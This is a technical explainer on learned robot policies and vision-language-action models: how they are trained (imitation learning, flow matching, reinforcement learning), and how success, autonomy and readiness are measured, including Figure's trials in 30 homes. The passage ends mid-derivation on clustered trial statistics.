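# Learned robots in the laboratory and in commercial use: capabilities, the deployment gap and safety assurance

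## What a learned robot policy is and how its readiness is judged

Most robots in use today repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Over the past few years, researchers and companies have built robots in which a neural network computes each movement from camera images and, often, a written or spoken instruction. Such robots have folded laundry, sorted parcels and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Few of them do paid work without human help. Engineers cannot check the safety of these robots by reading a program, because nobody wrote down the rules by which they move.

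A *policy* is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings, and any instruction, into its next movements. In a learned policy, that function is a neural network trained on data. A policy that takes images and language and outputs movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the term "VLA" to RT-2, a model from July 2023. "Robot foundation model" is the broader name for any model that developers pretrain on data from many tasks or robots and then adapt to a particular job.

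### One task under three kinds of control

Take a job common in factories: lifting a part out of a bin and setting it down for the next machine.

A scripted arm does this by replaying stored positions. An engineer guides the arm to the pick-up and drop-off points and saves each one. The arm then returns to those points very precisely, but if the part has shifted a few centimetres, the gripper misses it. The trade magazine Assembly calls it a truism that such a robot is only as good as the fixture, the clamp or tray that holds the part. The magazine lists two remedies, a camera or a more precise fixture, which costs more and makes the line less flexible.

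A robot with a camera can pick up a part that isn't in a fixed spot, but someone has to describe the part to it first. In *Picking Bins Empty* (2026), Töper, Yelvande and colleagues tested such a system on three car parts, in a project led from Mercedes-Benz. The software matches the depth camera's image to the part's CAD model (its digital drawing) to find the part's position and orientation. Beforehand, an experienced user spent 30 to 45 minutes per part marking on the model where the gripper may hold it. The arm uses the best-ranked grasp that it can reach without hitting anything. If the part moves, the software finds it again, but if it slides against the wall of the bin and the wall blocks every marked grasp, the arm stops and a person has to come.

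Teleoperation needs no CAD model or marked grasps. A person watches the scene, directly or through cameras, and steers the arm. When the part moves, the operator reaches somewhere else, but someone has to be at the controls for as long as the arm works. Teleoperation is also the main source of the recordings from which policies learn.

A learned policy needs those recordings in advance and, in principle, no other information about the part. If the part moves, the camera image changes, so the network's output should change too. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, likewise distinguishes learned mappings from manually designed rules.

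In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on five tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top jobs. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training. The exception, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts.

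Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. They found that the instruction influences the movement by two routes. In the image route, the model uses the object's name to pick out the matching region of the image. The direct route goes from the words to the action and pulls the arm towards the place associated with those words in training. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 of 200) because both routes lead to the same spot, so a test that leaves every object in place cannot reveal the fault.

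Training can prevent much of this. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported that models scoring above 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks nearly collapsed when objects changed position. But *RageVLA* (2026), a policy trained on artificially varied data, succeeds in about 96.5% of attempts after such a change. π0.5 itself scores 84.5% in a comparison in *CogACT2* (2026), which uses the layout changes of a different test suite, LIBERO-Plus. Tests that move objects evidently vary widely in difficulty. *Generalisation* means performance with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies absent from the training data, and *zero-shot* means a test in a new setting without further training there. Readers likewise learn little from either term unless the tester states what was new.

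### The control loop, and how errors grow

Kadam and Parsa write a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, and the robot's own state $q_t$, such as its joint angles and gripper opening. The output $A_t$ is an *action chunk*, a sequence of $H$ future movements that the network produces in one pass. The vertical bar marks a conditional probability, here the probability of each chunk given the observation, so the same scene can lead to slightly different movements on different occasions.

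The policy runs in a loop. The cameras record the scene, the network computes a chunk of actions, a lower-level controller turns the chunk into motor commands, and the arm moves. Policies output actions in chunks partly because large networks are slow. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, produces about six outputs a second on a high-end graphics card, while robots often need tens or hundreds of commands a second.

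While a chunk plays out, the arm moves *open-loop*, meaning that new images don't affect its motion. In *closed-loop* control, the robot uses new observations at every step. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that leading systems can run open-loop for half a second to a second. An item sliding at 20 cm per second travels 10 to 20 cm in that time. Yet policies that receive new images more often have tended to do worse. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of this to human demonstrators acting partly from memory, while the typical network receives only the last image or two. When they gave the network a long enough history, the policies that received new images most frequently performed best.

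A new camera image helps only if the network can handle what it shows. Each movement partly determines the next image, so an early mistake can lead to a scene that no demonstration contains. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) analyses how errors can accumulate as a result. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the demonstrator met. If errors did not affect later steps, a task of $T$ steps would have $T\epsilon$ errors on average. But an error can put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. The first error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and lead to at most $T$ errors in total, which gives an upper bound of $T^2\epsilon$ on the expected number. For a task of 100 steps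 with $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 10 errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps.

This is an upper limit, so the actual count may be lower. Ross and colleagues also showed that the count grows roughly in proportion to $T$ if training includes the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to and the demonstrator's response to each.

### Why ten centimetres can matter or not

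The consequences of an error depend on the kind of movement. *Locomotion* is moving the body itself, which for a legged robot largely means staying upright. *Navigation* is getting to a place without hitting anything. *Manipulation* is changing the position or state of objects, such as by grasping, inserting or folding. According to Kadam and Parsa, VLAs for manipulation usually output target positions for the gripper, while those for navigation output speeds or waypoints, and a separate controller executes both. This division is harder to maintain in a humanoid because the controller has to keep the robot balanced while the arms reach.

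In an early 2026 assessment, the research organisation Epoch AI found navigation the most mature of the abilities it examined. One reason it gave is that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it tries to grasp a glass. A hypothetical gripper that opens to 9 cm has 1 cm to spare on each side of a glass 7 cm wide. If it is 3 cm off, a finger comes down on the glass, and if it is 10 cm off, it misses the glass altogether. A robot that is 10 cm off in the middle of a room has touched nothing and can correct its course using the next image, although the same error would matter in a narrow doorway. Epoch AI's other two reasons are that navigation involves no contact forces to manage and that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably.

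### Five stages of readiness

Epoch AI sorts tasks into five stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Example in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have managed fragments of the task; the core abilities remain unproven even under controlled conditions | Assembling IKEA furniture: a Berkeley robot positions planks and a person does all the screwing |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case: robots have plugged cables into open, accessible ports only |
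| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities work with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting | Sorting packages on a conveyor: a humanoid from the company Figure did so for an hour, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, about four times slower than a worker |
| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or scope | Delivering restaurant food in small zones of a few cities |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven economic value that meets the field's safety and quality thresholds | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility: Amazon's Vulcan arm |

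A *pilot* is real work at a customer's site, limited in scope or time and done partly to test the robot. *Production deployment* is continuing paid work that meets the customer's requirements for quality, cost and safety.

A readiness stage is assigned to a task, based on the best robot available for it, and not to a robot or a company. The stage also depends on how the assessor words the task. Cooking is at the bottom of the scale, although chefs already use robot arms to cook meat, because Epoch AI's version of the task requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The upper stages are based partly on inference. Carrying passengers through a large building counts as a pilot, although no single robot has shown it can do the whole job. The assessors had no direct measure of reliability for this task, so they inferred it from the assumption that operators would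 not keep unreliable machines running. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a count of failures.

Readiness also differs from autonomy. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* grades robots by how independently they act, starting with Level 0 for scripted motion, which requires static surroundings and tasks. Level 0 arms are nonetheless standard equipment in car and electronics factories. The table above omits them because Epoch AI excluded scripted and teleoperated machines.

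The shape of a robot's body also doesn't show how autonomous it is. A humanoid can replay a script, follow an operator or run a learned policy, and the three can look identical on video. SONIC, a controller for humanoid bodies that Kadam and Parsa describe, accepts commands in the same format from a person in a virtual-reality headset or from a VLA. Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X, has watered plants in a demonstration that does not appear autonomous to Epoch AI. Sales figures are also weak evidence of what the robots can do. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* attributes most current demand for humanoids to research and marketing, since most of the machines cannot yet do much useful work. One exception is at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to insert connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability. Vulcan, the production example in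 the table, is an arm fixed in place rather than a humanoid.

### Success, interventions and autonomy

The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task as the tester defined it. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, marks each of $N$ trials with $y_i = 1$ for success and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, and counts failures and timeouts in the total:

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

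The formula does not specify what counts as a success, which is scored as 1. *AutoIntervene* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if the robot completes every subtask without human assistance. *HyperSim* (2026) reports two rates, one for success on the first attempt and one for success within three attempts.

An *intervention* occurs when a person takes over from, corrects or rescues a robot that was acting on its own. The *autonomy rate* is the share of working time, or of tasks, completed without an intervention. These definitions vary too. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) computes an intervention rate as the fraction of time steps with an intervention in progress, averaged over trials, and includes cases where the robot stops itself or asks for help.

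An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A robot packs 100 orders in 100 minutes. It gets 80 right at the first attempt and another 10 at the second or third. It jams on eight orders, and each time a person steps in for half a minute to get the order finished. In the remaining two orders it packs the wrong item, and nobody notices.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Success at the first attempt, without help | 80% |
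| Success within three attempts, without help | 90% |
| Autonomy rate by task (orders with no intervention) | 92% |
| Autonomy rate by time (96 of 100 minutes) | 96% |
| Orders packed correctly, help included | 98% |

Every figure is accurate. A robot can score 96% and still call for help every twelve and a half minutes, so the person can hardly leave. The 92% includes the two wrong orders because people don't intervene when they don't notice a mistake. If an autonomy rate is reported without a success rate, unnoticed errors can therefore count in the robot's favor.

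The bin-picking trials by Töper and colleagues produced an even wider gap on real hardware. With hand-marked grasps alone, the arm succeeded in 229 of 231 attempts (99.1%), but it removed only 50.9% of the 450 parts before it ran out of grasps it could reach. When the team let a neural network propose grasps directly from the camera's 3D data, the arm emptied every bin but needed 986 attempts to remove the 450 parts, a success rate of 45.6%. The success rate per attempt overstates the performance of a robot that stops when the remaining parts are hard to pick.

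A combination of the two methods emptied all 30 bins in the trials. Starting with hand-marked grasps, 83.6% to 91.9% of attempts succeeded, depending on the part. The team describes this as full clearance without human intervention, but on rare occasions the gripper lifted several tangled parts at once and somebody put them back in the bin by hand.

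## How robots learn physical skills

Robots usually learn to fold shirts from recordings of people doing it by steering a pair of robot arms. Physical Intelligence has used laundry as a test since its first model, π0, in October 2024. A year later, it used the same folding task to test a method for robots to improve from their own attempts. Together, the two projects cover learning a skill from the first recordings to the correction of mistakes on the job.

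### Recording and pretraining

While a person steers the robot's arms through a fold, a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands up to 50 times a second. Each recorded moment becomes a training example that pairs an observation with the actions that followed it.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) pretrained *π0* on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations of their own, plus public datasets that made up 9.1% of the mixture. Robots with different numbers of joints can share one network because the team gave each the same 18 slots for commands and filled the unused slots with zeros. To stop laundry data from dominating, they weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of examples. A combination with a hundred times as much data gets only about seven times the weight. The network began as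 PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. The team added an "action expert", which has 300 million more parameters and handles the robot's state and movements.

After pretraining alone, the model could fold a T-shirt laid flat on a table, with a near-perfect score over ten trials. Success meant folding in the sleeves and folding the shirt in half once. The model needed fine-tuning on a smaller set of carefully selected demonstrations to take crumpled clothes out of a bin, then flatten, fold and stack them. Fine-tuning sets ranged from five hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the hardest.

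Black and colleagues say they train in two stages because each kind of data lacks something. Skilled demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they give a network few examples of how to recover from one. The broad pretraining data contain plenty of mistakes and recoveries, but also slow and clumsy work. The benefit of pretraining varied in their tests. It sometimes doubled the score on a new task. When the task was to put a plastic container in a microwave, π0 was clearly better than older methods without pretraining after one hour of task data, but only about as good after five hours.

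### What imitation optimises

Training on demonstrations in this way is *imitation learning*, and its plainest form is *behavioural cloning*. The network's weights $\theta$ are adjusted to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o_t,\,A_t)} \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t),$$

where the sum runs over all recorded observations $o_t$ and the action chunks $A_t$ that followed them. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. It contains no term for whether the shirt ends up folded. Two deviations that are equally improbable under the policy add the same amount, even if one of them would ruin the fold.

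The sum also covers only situations the demonstrators reached, so errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are reversible. For a policy that errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

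$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A robot folding laundry loses only a few seconds if it folds a sleeve badly, so $u$ is small. A dropped glass stays broken, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

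Few people could look at a picture and state the right angle for each of a robot's joints, so in practice an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The takeover becomes training data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that, in theory, adding random noise to the expert's actions during the original recording makes it unnecessary to consult the expert repeatedly, because the data already include recoveries from small errors.

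### Flow matching: from noise to a movement

If half of the demonstrators fold the left sleeve first and half fold the right, a network that predicts a single movement and is trained to minimize squared error learns the average of the two, which takes the gripper between the sleeves. The π0 models can produce either movement because they start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in several steps. This method, called *flow matching*, is closely related to the diffusion models that generate images.

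For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk $A_t$ of 50 actions and a chunk $\varepsilon$ of random noise of the same size. It then draws a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. In between, it travels along a straight line with constant velocity $A_t - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the observation, and learns to output that velocity:

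$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t) - (A_t - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over recordings, noise and values of $\tau$. (Black and colleagues print the velocity with the opposite sign, but their own rule for generating movements requires this one.)

On the working robot there is no recorded chunk to aim at. The software draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocity from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$, in ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

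$$A_t^{\tau+\delta} = A_t^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t).$$

If the right value for a command is 0.8 and the noise value is −0.4, the ideal velocity is 1.2. Each step adds 0.12, so the value reaches 0.8 after ten steps. If 0.8 and −0.8 are both right, one for each sleeve, the network learns velocities that move positive starting values towards 0.8 and negative ones towards −0.8. The starting noise then determines which sleeve comes first, and the gripper doesn't end up in the middle.

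The ability to represent alternatives, which is the standard argument for such methods, may matter less in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found little sign of it in the diffusion policies they trained, which did not produce clearly distinct movements when given the same observation.

### Action tokens before and since

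The first VLAs produced movements the way language models produce text. RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) divided the range of each number in an action into bins and represented each bin with a token, the unit that language models process and generate. This let developers leave the language model's output stage unchanged, and Google trained RT-2 on web questions and robot movements together.

The drawback was speed. According to Kadam and Parsa, the largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three outputs a second on a cloud service. A language model generates tokens one after another, so at one token per number, a two-arm robot with 14 numbers per action needs 700 tokens in sequence for a chunk of 50 actions. Flow matching generates all 700 numbers together in ten passes. When Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on π0's data, it did badly even compared with a version of π0 trained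 for no more steps. They attributed this to OpenVLA's inability to output chunks.

Tokens have since come back in compressed form. FAST, a method from 2025, describes a chunk of actions by its frequency components, much as JPEG does with a picture. Kadam and Parsa report that it let token-based models match diffusion-based ones and made training up to five times faster. Several recent models use both techniques. In MolmoAct2, a vision-language model handles discrete tokens and a flow-matching expert produces the movement. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* and have released its weights and training data. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 divides the work the same way. Its developers also stop the expert's training errors from changing the rest of the network, because an untrained expert can damage what the vision-language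 model learned from the web.

### Fifty commands a second from two computations

On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk: 14 to encode three camera images, 32 to process the whole observation and 27 for the ten flow steps. The flow steps are fast because the software processes the observation once and reuses the result for all ten. The folding arms accept 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. The robot executes 25 of them before computing a new chunk, so it needs only two computations a second.

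During those 73 milliseconds, however, the arms need three or four more commands. If they wait for the new chunk, they pause. If they continue with the old chunk, they may jerk when they switch to a new one that begins with a different motion. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced real-time chunking to avoid both problems. The software estimates the coming delay from recent ones and freezes the commands that will run in the meantime. The network then fills in the rest of the new chunk to continue smoothly from the frozen commands.

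The correction takes computing time, so *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) trains the network to handle delays, which adds no computation on the robot. An older method averages the overlapping parts of successive chunks, but Black and colleagues found that it made π0 worse. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) shows that token-based models can also compute in the background. The paper also notes that an unbroken stream of commands does not guarantee smooth movement or a quick reaction to change.

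Besides hiding delay, chunks raise success rates, though researchers disagree about why. One common explanation is that chunks keep a movement consistent from one moment to the next. Another is that the robot makes fewer decisions per task and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested both explanations on 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO, using a policy that computed a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. This policy matched or beat the execution of whole chunks, although it didn't commit to a sequence of actions or make fewer decisions.

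The old image seems to help partly because people react with a delay. In the recordings, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one. This partly fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation that demonstrators act from memory. In some other settings, a fixed delay did not account for the whole benefit, but a randomly varying delay did. Lazzati and colleagues compare this result to an ensemble, a group of models whose individual errors partly cancel out. If they are right, developers could get the benefit of chunks without running the robot open-loop.

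### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy that only copies teleoperation is, at best, about as fast and reliable as its operators. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tried to go beyond that limit with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers.

The only reward information comes from people, who judge whether each attempt succeeded. The software turns that judgement into a reward $r_t$ for every time step:

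$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. The total reward of a successful attempt is thus minus the number of steps it took. A second network, the *value function* $V$, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how much reward is still to come. For a shirt that will soon lie folded on the stack, $V$ is close to zero. For a tangled shirt it is strongly negative.

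The value function makes it possible to judge individual movements. The *advantage* of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what $V$ had predicted:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $A$ stands for the advantage, not for a chunk. When Amin and colleagues refine a particular skill, they set $N = 50$, which is one second of movement. Suppose $V$ is −3,000 before the robot pulls at a sleeve, meaning about a minute of work is left. If $V$ is −2,900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, so the robot is one second further ahead than expected. If the shirt slips instead and $V$ falls to −3,200, the advantage is −250.

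A value function helps because a failure often shows up long after the mistake that caused it. In an example from Physical Intelligence's web article *π\*0.6* (2025), a robot struggles to insert the portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, into an espresso machine because it gripped it at the wrong angle. A good value function's estimate drops when the robot makes the bad grasp.

The last stage trains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with a label on each action. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text input "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent attempts count as positive, and it labels every human correction as positive. With $\ell$ for the instruction and $I_t$ for the label, the loss is

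$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the labelled term. In practice, the software drops the label from 30% of the examples, which has the same effect as choosing $\alpha$. At work, the robot always receives the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected in training. Bad attempts remain useful as examples of what the negative label means.

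Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two fixed arms with three cameras. Their baseline was the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations but without practice on the task. Throughput in the table is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
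| Fold varied laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, after a dip in the first round |

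Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, the second round mainly made the robot faster. The team also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. On the T-shirt task, two established reinforcement learning methods given the same practice data had far lower throughput than RECAP.

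In another experiment, the researchers laid out an orange T-shirt in a way that often led the baseline to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, reinforcement learning achieved this without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the result.

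RECAP still needs people to judge the outcomes, reset the scene and step in. Apart from what the operators show it, the robot explores only small variations on what it already does. This limited exploration works when the demonstrations show a reasonable way to do the task.

### Slow reasoning above fast balance

The folding arms stand on a fixed base, but a humanoid also has to keep its balance. Half a second between computations is far too long for that. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controller that divides the work among three layers.

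| Layer | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Scene and spoken or written instruction | A goal, encoded as numbers | Not published |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint positions, System 2's goal | Target positions for every joint | 200 a second |
| System 0 | Joint positions, motion of the body, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 a second |

For an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", System 2 sets the goal, and System 1 works out where the legs, arms and fingers should go. System 0 issues five commands for each of System 1's targets, so it can correct the robot's posture within milliseconds when a bowl turns out to be heavy. System 0 is a small network of ten million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

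In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. It performs 61 actions in four minutes without help, and at one point closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. The video is evidence that the robot can do this, but Figure published it without a success rate, so readers can't tell how often the robot succeeds.

### Why walking transfers from simulation better than cloth

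Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments running in parallel. The network learned by reinforcement to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Falls cost nothing there, but no simulator matches a real robot exactly. The usual answer is *domain randomisation*, in which each virtual robot gets slightly different physics, for example in floor friction, limb mass or motor strength. With $\xi$ for one such set of physical properties and $J$ for the expected reward, training looks for

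$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)\big],$$

the policy that does best on average over the whole range $p(\xi)$. If the real robot's properties lie within that range, the policy has in effect already practised on something like it.

Walking suits this method. A robot's body consists mostly of rigid parts whose lengths and masses the manufacturer knows, and it touches the world mainly through its feet, so there are fairly few uncertain quantities to vary. System 0 also receives no camera images, so the simulator does not have to reproduce what a kitchen looks like. A foot that lands slightly out of place usually does no harm, because the next few commands can correct the posture.

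Cloth is much harder to simulate. A shirt can bend almost anywhere, rubs against itself, and has a shape that depends on how it has been handled. A millimetre's difference in fingertip position can determine whether the gripper picks up one layer or two. Cables also twist, and they tend to spring back to their coiled shape. Randomisation covers errors in the simulator's parameters, such as a wrong friction value, but it helps little if the simulated fabric folds in ways that real fabric does not, because then no parameter setting matches reality.

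The methods that companies have chosen fit this explanation, although no controlled comparison supports those choices. Figure used simulation to teach its robots balance, while Physical Intelligence used real clothes to teach its robots to do laundry. Developers do use simulation for manipulation, but mostly in combination with other data. Kadam and Parsa note that Nvidia trained its humanoid model GR00T N1 on 780,000 simulated trajectories together with real robot data and human video.

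### Predicting the video first

Some developers have the network learn the physics from video, without a hand-built simulator. A *world model* predicts what the cameras will show next. In one design, the network generates images of the near future, such as a sleeve lying across the chest of the shirt, and another part works out the movements that would produce that scene. Video of people folding clothes can train the prediction even though it contains no robot commands. GR-2, a 2024 model, trained on 38 million web clips to generate video, then on about 40,000 robot trajectories.

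Fang and colleagues argue, however, that models which generate whole frames before each action are too slow for closed-loop control. A variant of their MolmoAct2 model predicts only depth, meaning how far away each part of the scene is, and updates only the regions that have changed. VLA-JEPA, from February 2026, predicts a compressed description of future frames without generating the pixels. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, still generates images of the next subgoal, but the robot keeps moving while the model prepares the next image.

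## What laboratory robots can do and how well it is measured

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots ran Helix 2.5, the successor to the controller used to load a dishwasher in January. They completed 237 of 420 trials (56%). Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), said on X that the robots were working "without any new training".

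The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained them to do the chores by fine-tuning a separate policy for each chore on data from other places. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean-language account that reproduces Figure's tables, gives the rules of the test. Each policy kept the same weights in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use results from the homes to choose between versions. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the test, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

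Before the fine-tuning, the network learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. None of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of it, according to Tencent Technology's (腾讯科技) *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, but that could still be many hours of video. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), reports that contributors at one point uploaded 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If 1.9% of a day's uploads at that rate showed bed-making, that would be about 820 hours. Figure filters the uploads before training, so the real amount is uncertain, but the network had probably trained on plenty of bed-making.

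### Scoring whole chores

Figure gave no credit for partly completed tasks. It counted a folded towel that missed the basket as a failure, as well as any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The robot had three minutes for each towel and one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet. Before every trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bed without following a fixed layout.

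| Chore | What counts as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

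Figure's text puts the last number at 9%, but as Park points out, 35 in 420 is 8.3%.

One stray toy fails the whole trial, so this scoring is hardest on long chores. Suppose each item goes right with the same probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. A chore with $k$ items then has a success rate of $S = p^k$, which gives

$$p = S^{1/k}.$$

For four towels, $p = 0.62^{1/4} \approx 0.89$. For 14 toys, $p = 0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$. The robot may have been more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, although its score for toys was much lower. These numbers are rough because failures are not independent. For example, a robot standing in a bad spot may miss several toys in a row.

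Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, a competitor developing its own household robot, responded to Figure's results by saying that Figure's robot fails almost half the time and that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday had earlier reported that its ACT-2 system folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园, 2026), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, warns against comparing the two results directly, since each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. But by the same arithmetic, a run of four at 99.1% per garment would still succeed about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%, so the difference in scoring explains little of the gap. The robots and the fabrics differed too, so the comparison still doesn't show which policy is better.

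### How precise the 56% is

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If Figure's 420 trials were independent, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval would give

$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} = 0.564 \pm 0.047,$$

or about 52% to 61%. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

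The trials were probably not independent, because Figure ran an average of 14 in each home. If a bed stands too close to the wall, it stands too close in every trial there. A second trial in the same bedroom therefore provides less new information than a trial in a different home. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. With $m$ trials per home, the variance of the estimate grows by the factor

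$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

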